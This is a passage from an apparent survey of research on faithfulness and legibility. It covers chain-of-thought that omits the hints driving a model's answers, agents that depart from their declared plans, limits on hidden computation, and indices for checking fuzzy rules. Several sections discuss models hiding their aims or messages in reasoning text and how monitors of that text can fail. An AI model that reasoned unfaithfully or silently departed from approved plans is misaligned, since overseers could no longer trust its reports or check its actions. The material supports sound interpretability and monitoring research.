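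The training carried over to new persuading cues, so the model hadn't simply memorised a list. But it didn't help with dissuading cues, which it should have done if the model had learned to report whatever influenced it. The model seems to have learned to report only persuading cues.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, generalise the idea behind such tests by counting a model's description of itself as faithful if it is consistent with the model's behaviour on other inputs. A text can meet this standard without causing anything. For example, a reader can correctly predict what the fan will do from the card of rules taped to it, even though the card has no effect on the fan.

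### The argument against reasoning text as explanation

Barez and colleagues use much of this evidence to argue that chain-of-thought is not explainability. Their argument has four premises:

1. An explanation of an output has to identify the factors that were causally important and describe correctly how they led to it.
2. Reasoning text often fails to do this. It omits hints and shortcuts, and it contains errors that the model corrects without comment.
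3. Better models will not necessarily fix the problem, because a Transformer computes along many routes at once and a text can follow only one.
4. Many researchers rely on the text anyway, including in medicine and robotics.

They conclude that reasoning text alone is not enough to explain an output, and that people should test the text before relying on it as an explanation. They still recommend using it for communication and monitoring.

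An early version of the paper, *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025), gives an example of the silent corrections in the second premise. The question is whether the product of the two smallest primes is greater than their sum. The reasoning text gives the product as 6 and the sum as "2 + 3 = 23", then concludes "6 > 5, so yes". The 5 must have come from somewhere other than the written sum.

The third premise is the weakest. The evidence for it comes mainly from small models, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge. More importantly, a single text can't describe every parallel route, but their definition of an explanation requires only the important factors, and a short text may have room for those. Models also differ too much in what they report for the architecture to be the only cause. Barez and colleagues themselves cite a study by Chua and Evans in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the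 time, while DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model without the same reasoning training, did so only 7% of the time.

One reply to this argument is that reasoning text can be useful without being complete, and Barez and colleagues largely agree when it comes to monitoring. Arcuschin and colleagues sensibly suggest that reasoning text is better for spotting unreliable answers than for certifying good ones. Barez and colleagues are less receptive to the objection that people also rationalise their decisions, so the standard is too high. They answer that people can use other evidence to cross-examine a human expert, that training can teach a model to hide its aims, and that researchers can inspect a model's activations in a way they can't inspect a person's thoughts.

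*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* disputes the evidence for the second premise. It argues that checking whether a text mentions a hint is a narrow test, and that a text may omit the hint because it compresses the reasoning. In its own experiments, at least 80% of the texts from three small models did not mention a hint that had changed the answer, but many of these texts passed other tests. For one model, in at least half of these texts that could be tested, making the model unlearn a step in the text changed its answer.

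The paper also sampled many texts for the same question and estimated the chance that at least one of k samples would mention the hint. With the professor hint and 16 samples, this chance was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. The paper takes the increase as a sign that the texts were merely incomplete. However, the chance of at least one mention rises with more samples whatever the reason for the omissions. If each text has a 15% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is

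1 − 0.85¹⁶ ≈ 0.93

A person usually reads one text, and 85% of the time that text would not mention the professor. For less conversational hints, such as data tags, extra samples made little difference in the small models. The paper argues that random variation would have produced similar growth for every hint, but a much lower starting rate of mentions would explain the difference equally well. If each text has a 0.1% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 samples mentions it is only 1.6%.

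The paper's best evidence comes from a test that kept the original prompt, without the hint, and replaced only the reasoning text with one the model wrote after seeing the hint. With the professor hint, this swap clearly raised the probability of the hinted answer for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the texts were judged not to mention the hint. The texts therefore influenced the answer and didn't just justify a decision already made. The judge model was often wrong, so some of these texts may have mentioned the hint, but the paper's other tests gave similar results when limited to texts with none of the hint's words.

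This shows that the text affects the answer, but not that it includes everything important. The model that copied the 32 would also pass this test, because the hint influenced its answer through the text, even though a reader couldn't tell from the text that there was a hint.

Unlike the false claim to have used a calculator, a text that gives sound reasons but leaves out a hint may contain no false statement. Barez and colleagues make a similar distinction between reasoning that hides the effect of a hint, which they call "actively misleading", and text that omits an internal shortcut, which they call "lossy, not false".

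An omission matters most when it would lead a reader to a wrong prediction. The original donut text contained nothing clearly untrue, but it gave readers good reason to expect the model to answer "no" whatever the user thought. Leaving out how the model added 36 and 59 would not lead to a wrong prediction as long as its method gives the same sums as carrying the 1.

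## Declared plans and the actions that follow

People can check a plan against what an agent does next, but what a mismatch means depends on the kind of plan. If the plan is a program that a machine executes, a departure from it is a malfunction. If it is a commitment that narrows later choices, the agent needs a good reason to depart from it. If it is advice that the agent consults when it helps, departures are ordinary.

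### Programs, advice and commitments

In *What are plans for?*, Agre and Chapman (1988) describe the program view of plans, which almost all earlier planning systems followed. In this view, a clever planner writes a list of basic actions, and a simple executor carries them out in order, returning control to the planner if it runs into a problem. Agre and Chapman make four objections. Working out such a plan can take an impractical amount of computation. The world changes in ways the planner didn't foresee. A simple executor needs every detail spelled out. The executor also has to connect the words in the plan with the things in front of it, which can take a lot of knowledge.

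In "What Are Plans For?", Agre and Chapman argue that a plan is better understood as one of several resources an agent uses as it keeps deciding what to do. In one test, three people used a single sentence of directions to walk about three blocks from Agre's flat to a subway station. All of them found it, although the directions left out a detour around a fence and named a street that had no sign at the junction. The walkers also had to be willing to disobey the directions when necessary, for instance if the street was full of slush.

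Suchman (1985), in *Plans and Situated Actions*, reaches a similar view through anthropology. A European navigator plots a course and tries to stay on it. A navigator from the Pacific islands of Truk sets off towards an island and responds to the wind, waves and stars. This navigator can point to the destination at any moment but can't describe the course. Suchman argues that all action is essentially like the Trukese navigator's, even when there is a plan. A plan made in advance is too vague to determine what people do, and an account given afterwards leaves out their improvisation. Suchman compares a plan to a map, which travellers have to match to the terrain. On this comparison, a plan can still influence action, since a different map may send a traveller somewhere else.

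*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) explains why an agent should usually stick to its plans. Thinking takes time, and the world may change while the agent thinks. Someone who has decided to attend a meeting can stop considering other ways to spend the afternoon and work out how to get there. The paper proposes a design in which a filter discards any option that conflicts with existing plans, unless the option meets a condition for overriding the filter.

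"Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning" gives the example of Rosie, a robot that goes to replace the tube in a faulty display and finds that the contrast is turned off. This triggers an override, so Rosie reconsiders and turns up the contrast instead. In another case, Rosie finds a spare tube slightly better than the one it brought, but installs its own without reconsidering. That can be the right policy if the better tube isn't worth the time needed to compare the two.

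A program with fully specified steps restricts an agent's actions completely. A commitment also restricts them, but a reader has to know what would cause the agent to override it. Advice alone doesn't rule out any action, even if it strongly influences the agent.

### Choosing each action afresh

In the common design that Oota and colleagues describe, a language-model agent's plan is advisory, because the model receives the plan as input at every turn but can choose any action. Training may have taught the model to follow its plans, but the design doesn't guarantee that it will.

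An agent's actions alone may not show which kind of plan it has. Agre and Chapman built Pengi, a program that plays an arcade game without making plans. In one situation, its penguin has to kick an ice cube into position and then kick it at a bee. A program executing a four-step plan might make the same moves. It would make the last kick because it had reached step four, whereas Pengi would make it because the cube was lined up with the bee.

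An executor that can run only the listed steps removes this uncertainty. If an agent takes five actions and chooses each from ten commands, there are 100,000 possible sequences, and a fixed plan allows only one of them. But designers often leave some freedom within the plan:

- The plan may leave out a command's arguments, the details it needs to run. If the last step is "send the file" and the model chooses the recipient from 50 contacts, 50 outcomes are possible, and the recipient may matter more than anything the plan specifies.
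- A step may be broad. "Fix the bug" leaves almost everything open.
- The agent may be able to replan. If it can rewrite the remaining steps after every action, the plan determines only the next step.

*ActionEngine* (2026) describes a web agent whose plan is a Python program that an executor runs one block at a time. If an error occurs, another component takes over and chooses actions one by one until it has solved the problem. This component may also change the plan. The original plan therefore constrains the agent only as long as nothing goes wrong.

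### Removing, enforcing and rearranging plans

Oota and colleagues tested three open-weight models on simulated household tasks, software repairs and two sets of web tasks. The models worked without a plan, with their own plan in the context, or with an executor that enforced a particular kind of plan. When the plan was in the context, a run counted as following it if every step that could be checked happened in the declared order, even if the model did other things in between. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

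| Tasks | Runs that kept to the plan in context | Success: no plan | Success: plan in context | Success: enforced, no replanning | Success: enforced, with replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household (ALFWorld) | 27.4% | 44.0% | 48.0% | 55.6% | 63.3% |
| Web (Mind2Web) | 44.6% | 5.8% | 3.8% | 4.8% | 5.3% |
| Web (WebArena) | 67.9% | 45.5% | 47.2% | 37.2% | 38.9% |
| Software (SWE-bench) | 25.4% | 38.4% | 36.0% | 37.2% | 39.5% |

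Putting the plan in the context made little difference to success, and enforcing a step-by-step plan produced a clear improvement only on the household tasks. Oota and colleagues emphasise a larger gain on those tasks, from 48% to 92%. But the executor that achieved it carried out several plans and kept the best result, so the gain doesn't show what an agent would achieve by following one plan more faithfully.

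Models kept to longer plans less often. On the household tasks, they kept to 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of plans with six or seven. Some decline is inevitable because a single missed step counts as failure. An agent that keeps to each step 80% of the time would keep to 33% of five-step plans and 21% of seven-step plans. DeepSeek's decline was about that size, while the other two models declined more steeply. The measured percentages are rough, since the automatic check agreed only modestly with two human annotators (κ = 0.31 and 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement), who agreed with each other about as poorly.

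In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues varied the plan given to agents and analysed 21,120 runs in which four models tried to fix software bugs. The plan came from the system prompt, not from the agents, and was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. In other runs, the researchers removed, added or reordered phases, or left out the plan.

All four models fixed fewer bugs without a plan, but GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small did only slightly worse. Those two still followed much of the standard workflow, presumably because they had learned it in training. An agent can therefore appear to comply with a plan that has little effect on it. When the plan told agents to patch the bug before reproducing it, Devstral-small still reproduced it first. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight from finding the code to patching it, as the new plan required, and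 fixed 196 of 497 bugs instead of 191.

The two DeepSeek models complied less with the standard plan than the other two models did, but removing it reduced their performance more. A plan can evidently help an agent even when an observer can't use it to predict what the agent will do. Repeating the plan every five steps made all four models more successful, which suggests that its influence fades as the context fills up.

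Liu and colleagues calculate compliance as

compliance = ∛(coverage × order × fidelity)

where coverage is the share of planned phases that occur, order is the share that occur in the right sequence, and fidelity falls if the agent adds other phases. An agent that finds the code, patches it and stops has skipped half the plan. Its coverage and order are both 0.5 and its fidelity is 1, so it scores 0.63. This score doesn't mean that the plan controlled 63% of the run, or indeed any of it.

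Replacing the content of a plan is a more direct test. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) gave two driving models written reasons to brake hard, turn or accelerate in the same scene. The planned path stayed nearly the same whenever the model had either camera images or the car's recent motion, both of which are available in ordinary driving. In one model, the text had a small effect once the images were removed.

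Plans seem to affect actions more in *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), which describes agents that handle locked and unlocked files. After an agent finished reasoning, researchers edited its text to say that a locked file was unlocked. In two small Qwen models, this made the agent more likely to move the file, but the effect was only about a quarter as large as that of swapping the whole reasoning text. In one case, the edited text listed the file as unlocked but still ended with the old conclusion not to touch it, and the agent left the file alone. The action may have depended on the conclusion rather than the stated facts.

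### A plan with one altered step

Suppose a user asks an agent to send Ana the total of the March sales, and the agent declares this plan:

1. Open the sales folder.
2. Find the March spreadsheet.
3. Add up the sales.
4. Save the total in "summary.txt".
5. Email the file to Ana.

Before the agent acts, an experimenter changes the file name in step 4 to "totals.txt". The user didn't ask for a particular name, so the change introduces no error. The experimenter also has to change any other copy of the name in the context, or the agent could take the old name from its earlier reasoning. Removing the whole plan would be a less precise test because it also shortens the context. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) explains that such comparisons need controls, such as filler of the same length or a shuffled plan.

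If the agent now saves "totals.txt", step 4 probably determined the name. A single run could be a coincidence, so the experimenter should repeat the test with both versions of the plan. If the agent uses "totals.txt" in 2 of 100 runs with the original plan and in 80 of 100 with the altered one, the edit accounts for about 78 of those 80 runs. This is evidence only about step 4, and the agent might still ignore step 2 and find the spreadsheet from the user's request.

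If the agent keeps using "summary.txt" and gives no reason, the written step did not determine the name. The agent's preference for that name may have led it both to write the name into the plan and to use it. The plan would then have predicted the action correctly without causing it.

The agent might instead announce before saving that it will use "summary.txt" because every other report in the folder has that name. The experimenter can test this explanation by renaming the other reports. If the agent then uses "totals.txt", the explanation was probably correct, and the plan does guide the agent when there is no reason to depart from it.

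The agent may also try to save "totals.txt" and fail. This failure reflects its abilities and doesn't show that it ignored the plan. The distinction matters in robotics, where *Do What You Say* (2025) attributes most task failures to robots whose movements don't carry out their written plan.

Changing "March" to "April" in step 2 of the plan would be a worse test, because a good agent should notice the conflict with the user's request and use the March figures anyway. Ignoring the altered step would therefore not show that the plan is useless. Tests that plant errors in reasoning text have the same problem.

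### When an agent should depart from its plan

An agent that always follows its plan will sometimes do the wrong thing. Liu and colleagues found bugs that agents fixed only without a plan. With the standard plan, the agents wrote faulty tests to reproduce these bugs and then kept trying to satisfy those tests. Without the plan, they skipped the tests and wrote a correct patch, although they may have seen the solution in training.

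Revising a plan can help too. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), agents rewrote their plans after exploring a website. Exact matches between the steps of their plain-language plans and those of human plans fell from 60.6% to 56.1%, but the agents completed more of their subgoals, so similarity to a human plan was a poor guide to whether a plan would work. In Oota and colleagues' experiments, an executor that could replan did better than one that couldn't for all three models on the household tasks, but worse for two of the three on software repairs.

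*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could change plans when functions they needed suddenly became unavailable. Every task could still be solved another way, but the agents generally struggled to find and carry out a backup plan.

There are good reasons to let an agent be flexible in how it carries out a declared plan, but they don't show that users can rely on the plan. A user who approves a plan to email a spreadsheet to Ana has not approved sending it to someone else, even if the agent has a sensible reason. An agent can be flexible about how it finds the spreadsheet and still have to ask before changing the recipient.

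An experimenter can test whether a departure from the plan was a justified revision by removing the supposed reason for it. Suppose the agent abandons step 2 in 45 of 50 runs when the March spreadsheet is missing, but in only 2 of 50 when it is present. The missing file then explains most of the departures. If the agent abandons the step in 45 of 50 runs either way, the missing file explains none of them, even if the agent gives it as the reason. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) uses a judge to look for the trigger of each change of plan and decide whether the change was justified. This helps find bad revisions, but a record of one run can't show what the agent would have done without the trigger.

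When an agent departs from its declared plan, announcing the change beforehand is better than explaining it afterwards, because the user can object and an observer can check whether the agent does what it announced. An explanation given afterwards can make almost any action look reasonable, as Suchman warns about accounts of human action. But the agent may not act on its announcement, or may give a false reason for the change. Announcing every small change would also make the important ones easy to miss.

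If a model departs from its plan without saying so, that doesn't prove the plan never mattered. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug on easy problems and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. That looks like a sensible adjustment, although a habit learned in training could produce the same pattern.

A further clue is whether an agent updates the rest of its plan after changing one part. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* distinguishes reconsidering an intention, which reopens the question of what to do, from revising the plan after choosing something else. Someone who cancels a trip to New York to attend a concert in Washington instead should also cancel the New York hotel. An agent that decides to put the sales total in the body of the email should likewise drop the steps that save and attach a file. Making such changes at least keeps the plan consistent.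 If the agent leaves the old steps in place and ignores them, users have little reason to rely on the next plan it declares.

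## Designs that force the output through the description

An agent can ignore a plan in its context because nothing in its design stops it. Designers can prevent this by building a system whose output has to pass through the description, such as an executor that can run only the steps listed in a plan. Limiting how much fuzzy sets overlap and rounding concept scores to 0 or 1 serve the same purpose. Each of these designs constrains only part of the computation.

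### Running the description

The most direct method is to have a language model write a program and let an interpreter run it. For the triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, the model might write

a = 5, b = 12

c = √(a² + b²)

answer = a + b + c

and the interpreter returns 30. The model has no part in this last step. The program allows exactly one output, and edits work as a reader would predict, so changing the legs to 8 and 15 gives 40. The program therefore binds the output completely.

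The interpreter doesn't constrain how the model chooses the program, though. Suppose the prompt includes the false hint that the sides add up to 32 cm. The model could write "answer = 32" or set c to 15, and the interpreter would return 32 either way. Both programs determine the output as fully as the correct one does. A reader could spot the wrong value of c, but the program wouldn't show that the hint caused it.

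Running the program on other triangles helps. If it returns the right perimeter for any two legs, the model can't have fitted it to one answer it had already reached. Having the model write the program before it sees the numbers is safer still. But both methods work only for tasks that a program can express. Nobody can write a short program that decides whether a letter is a complaint, and a program that asks a language model to decide still contains the unreadable computation.

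For such tasks, developers can put fixed questions to a model and use a rule to turn its answers into a decision. *Measuring What Matters* describes these "typed decision models", in which a language model picks one of several options for each question and gives a probability for each. It treats the system as a concept bottleneck model whose concepts are the questions. For example, if a shop refunds a customer only if the model answers "yes" to both "Is the item damaged?" and "Did the customer report it within 30 days?", anyone who has the two answers can work out the decision.

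*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives the calculation for a single question. A network g reads the input s, the question q and the list of options O, and gives each option a score z. The system then turns the scores into probabilities:

zⱼ = g(s, q, oⱼ | O)

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ/T) / Σ exp(zₗ/T)

T controls how even the probabilities are. With T at 1, scores of 2 and 0 become probabilities of 88% and 12%. The design constrains the form of the answer, since the probabilities must add up to 1 and cover only the listed options. But it does not constrain g, which is an entire language model. If an angry tone in the customer's letter raises the score for "damaged", the shop will pay the refund and record damage as the reason.

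*Typed Decision Models* (2026) specifies that the model answers each question without seeing its answers to the others. This makes it harder for the model to choose answers that fit one decision, but it still can, because it sees the same letter with every question. If developers train the model on the final decisions, they reward answers that lead to the right decision, whether or not the answers are true.

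The answers can also mean something other than what a developer intended. Each option has a short label and a definition, and *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) describes experiments that separate the two, in which the labels override the definitions. A shop that defines "damaged" to exclude scratches may therefore get answers based on the everyday meaning of the word. Questions with ordered levels have a different problem, because the system returns the average level. A model that gives 50% to level 0 and 50% to level 2 returns 1, a level to which it gave no probability.

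The rule may also use the probabilities instead of the chosen options, as *Typed Decision Models* expects. In that case, a reader who sees only "yes" can't work out the decision. Small differences in probability can also carry hidden information, as they did in the model that distinguished crows from ravens.

### Keeping the question out of the answer

A language model that writes out its reasoning can still compute its answer directly from the prompt. Computing the answer from the written reasoning alone prevents this, but Wang and colleagues warn against requiring it from the start of training. Training data supply the right answer, but many valid lines of reasoning lead to it. If the text alone has to determine the answer, the model may learn to write poor reasoning that "simply reveal[s] the answer". For example, the text "The perimeter is 30 cm" would meet the requirement even though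 the model had worked out the perimeter before writing anything.

Their method, CASE, instead lets the model read the question while it reasons and intervenes only when it answers. The training uses four sets of examples:

1. Questions with reasoning text and a correct answer, both written by a stronger model.
2. The same questions with text that argues for a different answer, followed by that answer.
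3. The questions with an added false cue, such as a professor's supposed opinion, followed by the original text and answer.
4. The original text and answer with the question removed.

The model learns to write reasoning only from the first set. It learns from the other three to give whatever answer the text supports. When the trained model answers a new question, a mask stops it from using the question's words directly.

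The mask blocks the direct route but leaves others open. The activations for the reasoning text can still carry information from the question. In multiple-choice tests, the answer options stay visible. For true-or-false questions, the mask covers only 80% of the question, because the model needs some of the text to identify the claim it is evaluating.

The design worked well on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions. When Wang and colleagues kept the reasoning text and swapped the question, the original Llama-3.1-8B model changed 32.4% of its answers, but only 0.8% after CASE. On true-or-false questions, however, the share of changed answers rose from 38.2% to 48.0%. It was 22.6% when the trained model had no mask and 65.0% when the mask covered the whole question. Wang and colleagues suggest that heavy masking makes it hard for the model to keep to the right decision. But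 random guessing would change only about half of the answers, so at 65% some information about the new question was probably still getting through in the activations.

A stricter version deletes the question before the model answers and recomputes the activations from the text. Compared with masking, this lowered accuracy from 94.4% to 93.8% on an easier set of science questions and from 86.8% to 85.6% on ARC-Challenge. These drops amount to three and six questions out of 500, so the words usually contained nearly everything the model needed.

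Wang and colleagues still prefer masking, partly because the stricter version did worse on most of their tests of faithfulness. Those results are hard to interpret because replacing the reasoning with dots left about 63% of the stricter version's answers unchanged on the easier set. A model that saw only dots and answer options should mostly have been guessing, so perhaps the question was visible during that test.

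### Limiting hidden computation

Korbak and colleagues argued that a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through a Transformer's written text. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantify this argument in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a system can do between one readable point and the next. In an ordinary language model, the readable points are the tokens.

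To calculate it, they break the network down into small operations, each of which either combines two numbers or transforms one. Operations that don't depend on each other count as simultaneous. Adding four numbers therefore takes two steps, because the first step can add two pairs at once, and adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up. One example is a network with a single input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and a single output:

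first layer: 1 (multiply) + 1 (activation function) = 2

second layer: 1 (multiply) + 2 (add) + 1 (activation function) = 4

output: 1 (multiply) + 2 (add) = 3

The depth is at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. A shallower arrangement of operations might compute the same function.

For Google's Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, the bound is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens. At the model's maximum length of about 32,000 tokens, this comes to 4,490. For the version with 27 billion parameters, the bound is 11,662. Other architectures have very different bounds. In the table below, L is the number of layers, D is the number of activations per token in each layer, and R is the number of reasoning steps.

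| Architecture | How the bound grows |
|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in text | L × (log T + log D) |
| Text diffusion model, which revises a whole draft repeatedly | As for one revision, however many there are |
| Recurrent network, which passes activations from token to token | (L + T) × log D |
| Transformer that reasons in activations instead of text | R × L × (log T + log D) |
| Any model with an unreadable memory that lasts between queries | No limit |

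If the smallest Gemma model reasoned for 1,000 steps in its activations, its bound would rise from 4,490 to roughly 4.5 million.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, have less depth than other models. Their automatic calculator gave a depth of 4,096 for one such model and 11,268 for a Gemma model with a similar number of active parameters. But the first model had 28 layers and the second had 48, which would explain about two thirds of the difference if every layer added the same depth.

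A model's architecture limits the length of its hidden computation. If a task needs more sequential steps than the model's opaque serial depth allows, the model can't do it in its activations alone and has to write something down. Under widely believed conjectures in complexity theory, shallow circuits can't solve some problems that an ordinary computer solves efficiently, including a standard form of planning.

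A model can still do any computation shorter than the bound without text, and the bound allows thousands of successive operations. Some of these operations are as small as a single addition, so nobody can convert the bound into a number of human reasoning steps. The bound gives no reason to think a model needs text for the triangle problem. Even on a task that does require text, the model could use the text for a long calculation and take a crucial choice straight from a hint.

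The bound also doesn't show that the text means what it appears to say, because the calculation assumes that tokens are readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this assumption separately, arguing that models learn to use words by imitating people, so the words in their reasoning should carry their usual meanings. They acknowledge that this is "not a guarantee", that a large increase in reinforcement learning could weaken it, and that Transformers can hide messages in ordinary-looking text. They suggest rewording the text and checking whether the model still performs as well, a test that Lanham and colleagues' model passed in 2023.

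Readable steps may not explain the reasoning between them either. If a text diffusion model changes its draft from "The answer is 8" to "The answer is 7", a reader can see that the model's best guess has changed but not why.

### Naming what each unit detects

Mark Oskin, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, has tried to make the network's own parts readable. Most of a Transformer's parameters are in its feed-forward layers, whose units normally have no stated meaning. Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, replaces many of them with fuzzy operations on two values between 0 and 1:

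A = σ(Wₐx), B = σ(W_b x)

"A and B" = A × B

"A and not B" = A × (1 − B)

Here x stands for the incoming activations, Wₐ and W_b are learned weights, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If A is 0.9 and B is 0.2, "A and B" is 0.18 and "A and not B" is 0.72. Another set of learned weights then determines what the unit adds to the rest of the network, and the design doesn't restrict those weights.

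*Legible-by-Construction* (Oskin, 2026) extends the idea to attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, and explains why the output has to stay unconstrained. An earlier design tied each attention head's output to the vocabulary so that people could read which words the head made more likely. During training, the heads stopped responding to the input and produced a constant output that matched how common each word is. The working design constrains only what a unit detects.

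Even the detecting half is only partly constrained. The design fixes the "and" and the "not", but training determines what A and B respond to, and people name them afterwards. In terms of McDermott's test, every unit starts out as "G1 and not G2". When one of Oskin's models completed "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst", one of the main contributors was a unit that promotes superlatives such as "greatest". Both its A and its B responded to determiners, a class of words that includes "the", so a reader could not have predicted a superlative from the description "determiner and not determiner".

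*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) reports that 78% of the A and B values in the feed-forward layers of its most readable model were clear detectors, meaning they were usually close to 0 or 1 and varied with the context. But only 38.7% belonged to units whose output decoded to a nameable category of words. A learned translation for each layer raised this to 65.3%.

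Training clear detectors was difficult because the obvious penalty can't distinguish them from dead units. For a value v with mean μ, the penalty averages

mean of v(1 − v) = μ(1 − μ) − variance

A detector that is 0 half the time and 1 the other half has a penalty of 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. A unit stuck at 1 also has a penalty of 0, and it is easier to produce. With this penalty, only 2% of the values in the feed-forward layers were clear detectors, and most were constants. Oskin added a second penalty for values that hardly vary, which raised the share of clear detectors to 25%. Letting each unit learn its own mixture of logical and ordinary behaviour raised it to 78%.

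Oskin set A in one unit to respond to "king" and B to respond to "France", and the unit's "A and B" output was above zero only when both words were present. The logical form therefore constrains what the unit detects. But removing any one of the "A and B" units that the model had learned barely changed its predictions, although removing all of them clearly made the predictions worse. So a reader can't tell from a unit's name what the model would do without it.

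*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) addresses the unconstrained half, what a component writes, by naming it after the predictions it drives. In one ordinary Transformer, eight components were enough to produce a typical prediction when everything else at that position was set to zero. However, the method interprets a finished model and doesn't limit what the components write.

### What the designs cost

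The table compares accuracy with and without each constraint. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The LAMBADA rows cover legible models trained for one or two passes over their data, and the one-pass baseline comes from *Legible-by-Construction*.

| Constraint | Task | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label computed from a full list of concepts | Types of robot | 88% | 84.5% |
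| Label computed from an incomplete list | Types of robot | 88% | 77.6% |
| Mask on the question, no CASE training | ARC-Challenge | 86.2% | 84.4% |
| Mask on the question, after CASE training | ARC-Challenge | 88.8% | 86.8% |
| Legible units, one pass through the data | LAMBADA | 25.4% | 23.2% |
| Legible units, two passes | LAMBADA | 27.5% | 26.2% to 26.4% |

Human correction can make up for the accuracy lost by using concepts if the corrections are good. In *Measuring What Matters*, giving the full-list model the true value of every concept raised its accuracy to 92.0%, above the ordinary network's 88%. With a simulated expert who was right 80% of the time, the model reached 88.6% when the expert corrected at most one concept per robot, but only 86.0% when the expert corrected all of them. With the incomplete list, correcting every listed concept raised accuracy from 77.6% to 85.7%. This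 was still below the ordinary network because 40% of the test robots had a type of foot that the list didn't cover, and the corrected model was right about only 77% of those robots.

On some tasks the constraint improves the result. *Measuring What Matters* also tested models that check whether a completed Sudoku board is valid. The models could pass difficult boards to a person but had to judge 99% of the rest correctly. Under that requirement, a model that checked the 27 rows, columns and blocks separately could judge 79.8% of the boards, while an ordinary network could judge 2.6%. The task suits the design unusually well, since a board is valid exactly when all 27 checks succeed. But errors accumulate over long lists of concepts. If each check were independently wrong 1% of the time, the model would reject 1 − 0.99²⁷, or about 24%, of valid boards.

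CASE lowered accuracy on ARC-Challenge by about two percentage points, not counting the benefit of the extra training. On the easier science questions, the mask made the untrained model slightly more accurate and the trained one slightly less. CASE took 4.55 seconds per question, compared with 3.14 for the original model.

Oskin describes the legible models as equal in quality to ordinary ones, and they were equal on a grammar test after one pass. The LAMBADA results are less clear. In *Through the Looking Glass*, five successful training runs of an ordinary model scored between 24.8% and 27.4%, differing only in their random starting point and the order of the data. The most readable model scored 23.2%, below that range, although the two setups may not match exactly. All of the legible models have only 125 million parameters, so the loss in quality at the size of a commercial model is unknown.

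These designs also reduce flexibility. Keeping opaque serial depth low rules out recurrent networks, reasoning in activations and unreadable memory, whatever their advantages. A feed-forward layer made entirely of Oskin's original logical units failed within about 16,000 training steps. A typed decision model has to divide its probability among the listed options, so it will give an answer even when none of them fits, unless the developer has included "none of these" as an option.

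## Which indices detect a loss of constraint

Designers who give up some accuracy to make a description constrain the output need a way to check that it does. Researchers have proposed many interpretability indices. To test whether one of them can detect a loss of constraint, a researcher can start with a system whose description constrains its output, deliberately remove the constraint, and see whether the index changes. If it doesn't, the index can't be used as evidence that a description constrains the output.

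The fan controller is small enough for this test to work by hand. Its rules give a speed of 20 for a low temperature and 80 for a high one, and the fan speeds up steadily from 20 at 0 degrees to 80 at 40 degrees. Here are five ways to break the connection:

- Correction: an unreadable network adds 60 − 3x to the speed, so the fan slows from 80 to 20 as the room warms.
- Swap: someone exchanges the curves for "low" and "high". The fan again slows from 80 to 20.
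- Overlap: the curves become so wide that the share of the "high" rule only rises from 45% to 55% across the whole range. To compensate, the speeds in the rules become −250 and 350. The fan runs exactly as before.
- Humidity: in damp air, the controller squares the degree of "high" and gives "low" the remainder. At 20 degrees the fan runs at 50 on a dry day and 35 on a damp one, although neither rule mentions humidity.
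- Bypass: the controller takes each speed from a stored table that matches the rules. The fan runs exactly as before, but editing the rules has no effect.

### How the existing indices respond

The table shows whether each index changes, with its value for the intact fan in brackets. For the Rule Meaning Index, each conclusion is a triangle that extends 20 on either side of the stated speed. Leakage is how much information the degree of "high" adds about humidity when the temperature is already known, assuming half of all days are damp.

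| Index | Correction | Swap | Overlap | Humidity | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, conditions and labels (2 of each) | No: the network isn't a rule | No: same labels | No: still two rules | No: no new label | No: the rules are still there |
| Coverage (100%) | No: same curves | No: the curves still span the range | No: wider curves cover more | No: the degrees still add up to 1 | No: same curves |
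| Distinguishability, by the possibility measure (0.5) | No: same curves | No: same overlap | Yes: rises to 0.91 | No: the curves still cross at 0.5 | No: same curves |
| GM3M, against the original curves (1) | No: same curves | Yes: 0, because the peaks have moved 40 degrees | Yes: falls, because the areas grow | Only if someone measures the damp-air curve | No: same curves |
| Rule Meaning Index (1) | Yes: 0, because the fan runs at 20 when "high" fits best | No: "high" now fits best at 0 degrees, where the fan runs at 80 | Yes: 0, because 80 is far from 350 | No: humidity has no effect at 0 or 40 degrees | No: same speeds |
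| Leakage (0 bits) | No: the degrees depend only on temperature | No: same reason | No: same reason | Yes: 1 bit | No: same degrees |

The counts and coverage stay the same through all five changes, even when the fan does the opposite of what its rules state. Gacto and colleagues found that most papers on fuzzy systems relied on counts, so most published scores would not have detected any of the changes. Mencar and colleagues' logical test doesn't help either, because two rules this simple can't be simplified further, so they pass automatically.

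Each of the other indices detects the kind of damage it was designed for. Distinguishability detects only excessive overlap. The Rule Meaning Index is the only one in the table that detects the correction, because it is the only one calculated from the fan's speed. But it uses the speed at only two temperatures, 0 and 40 degrees. A correction of x(40 − x)/10 is zero at both, so the index would still be 1 even though the correction adds 40 to the speed at 20 degrees.

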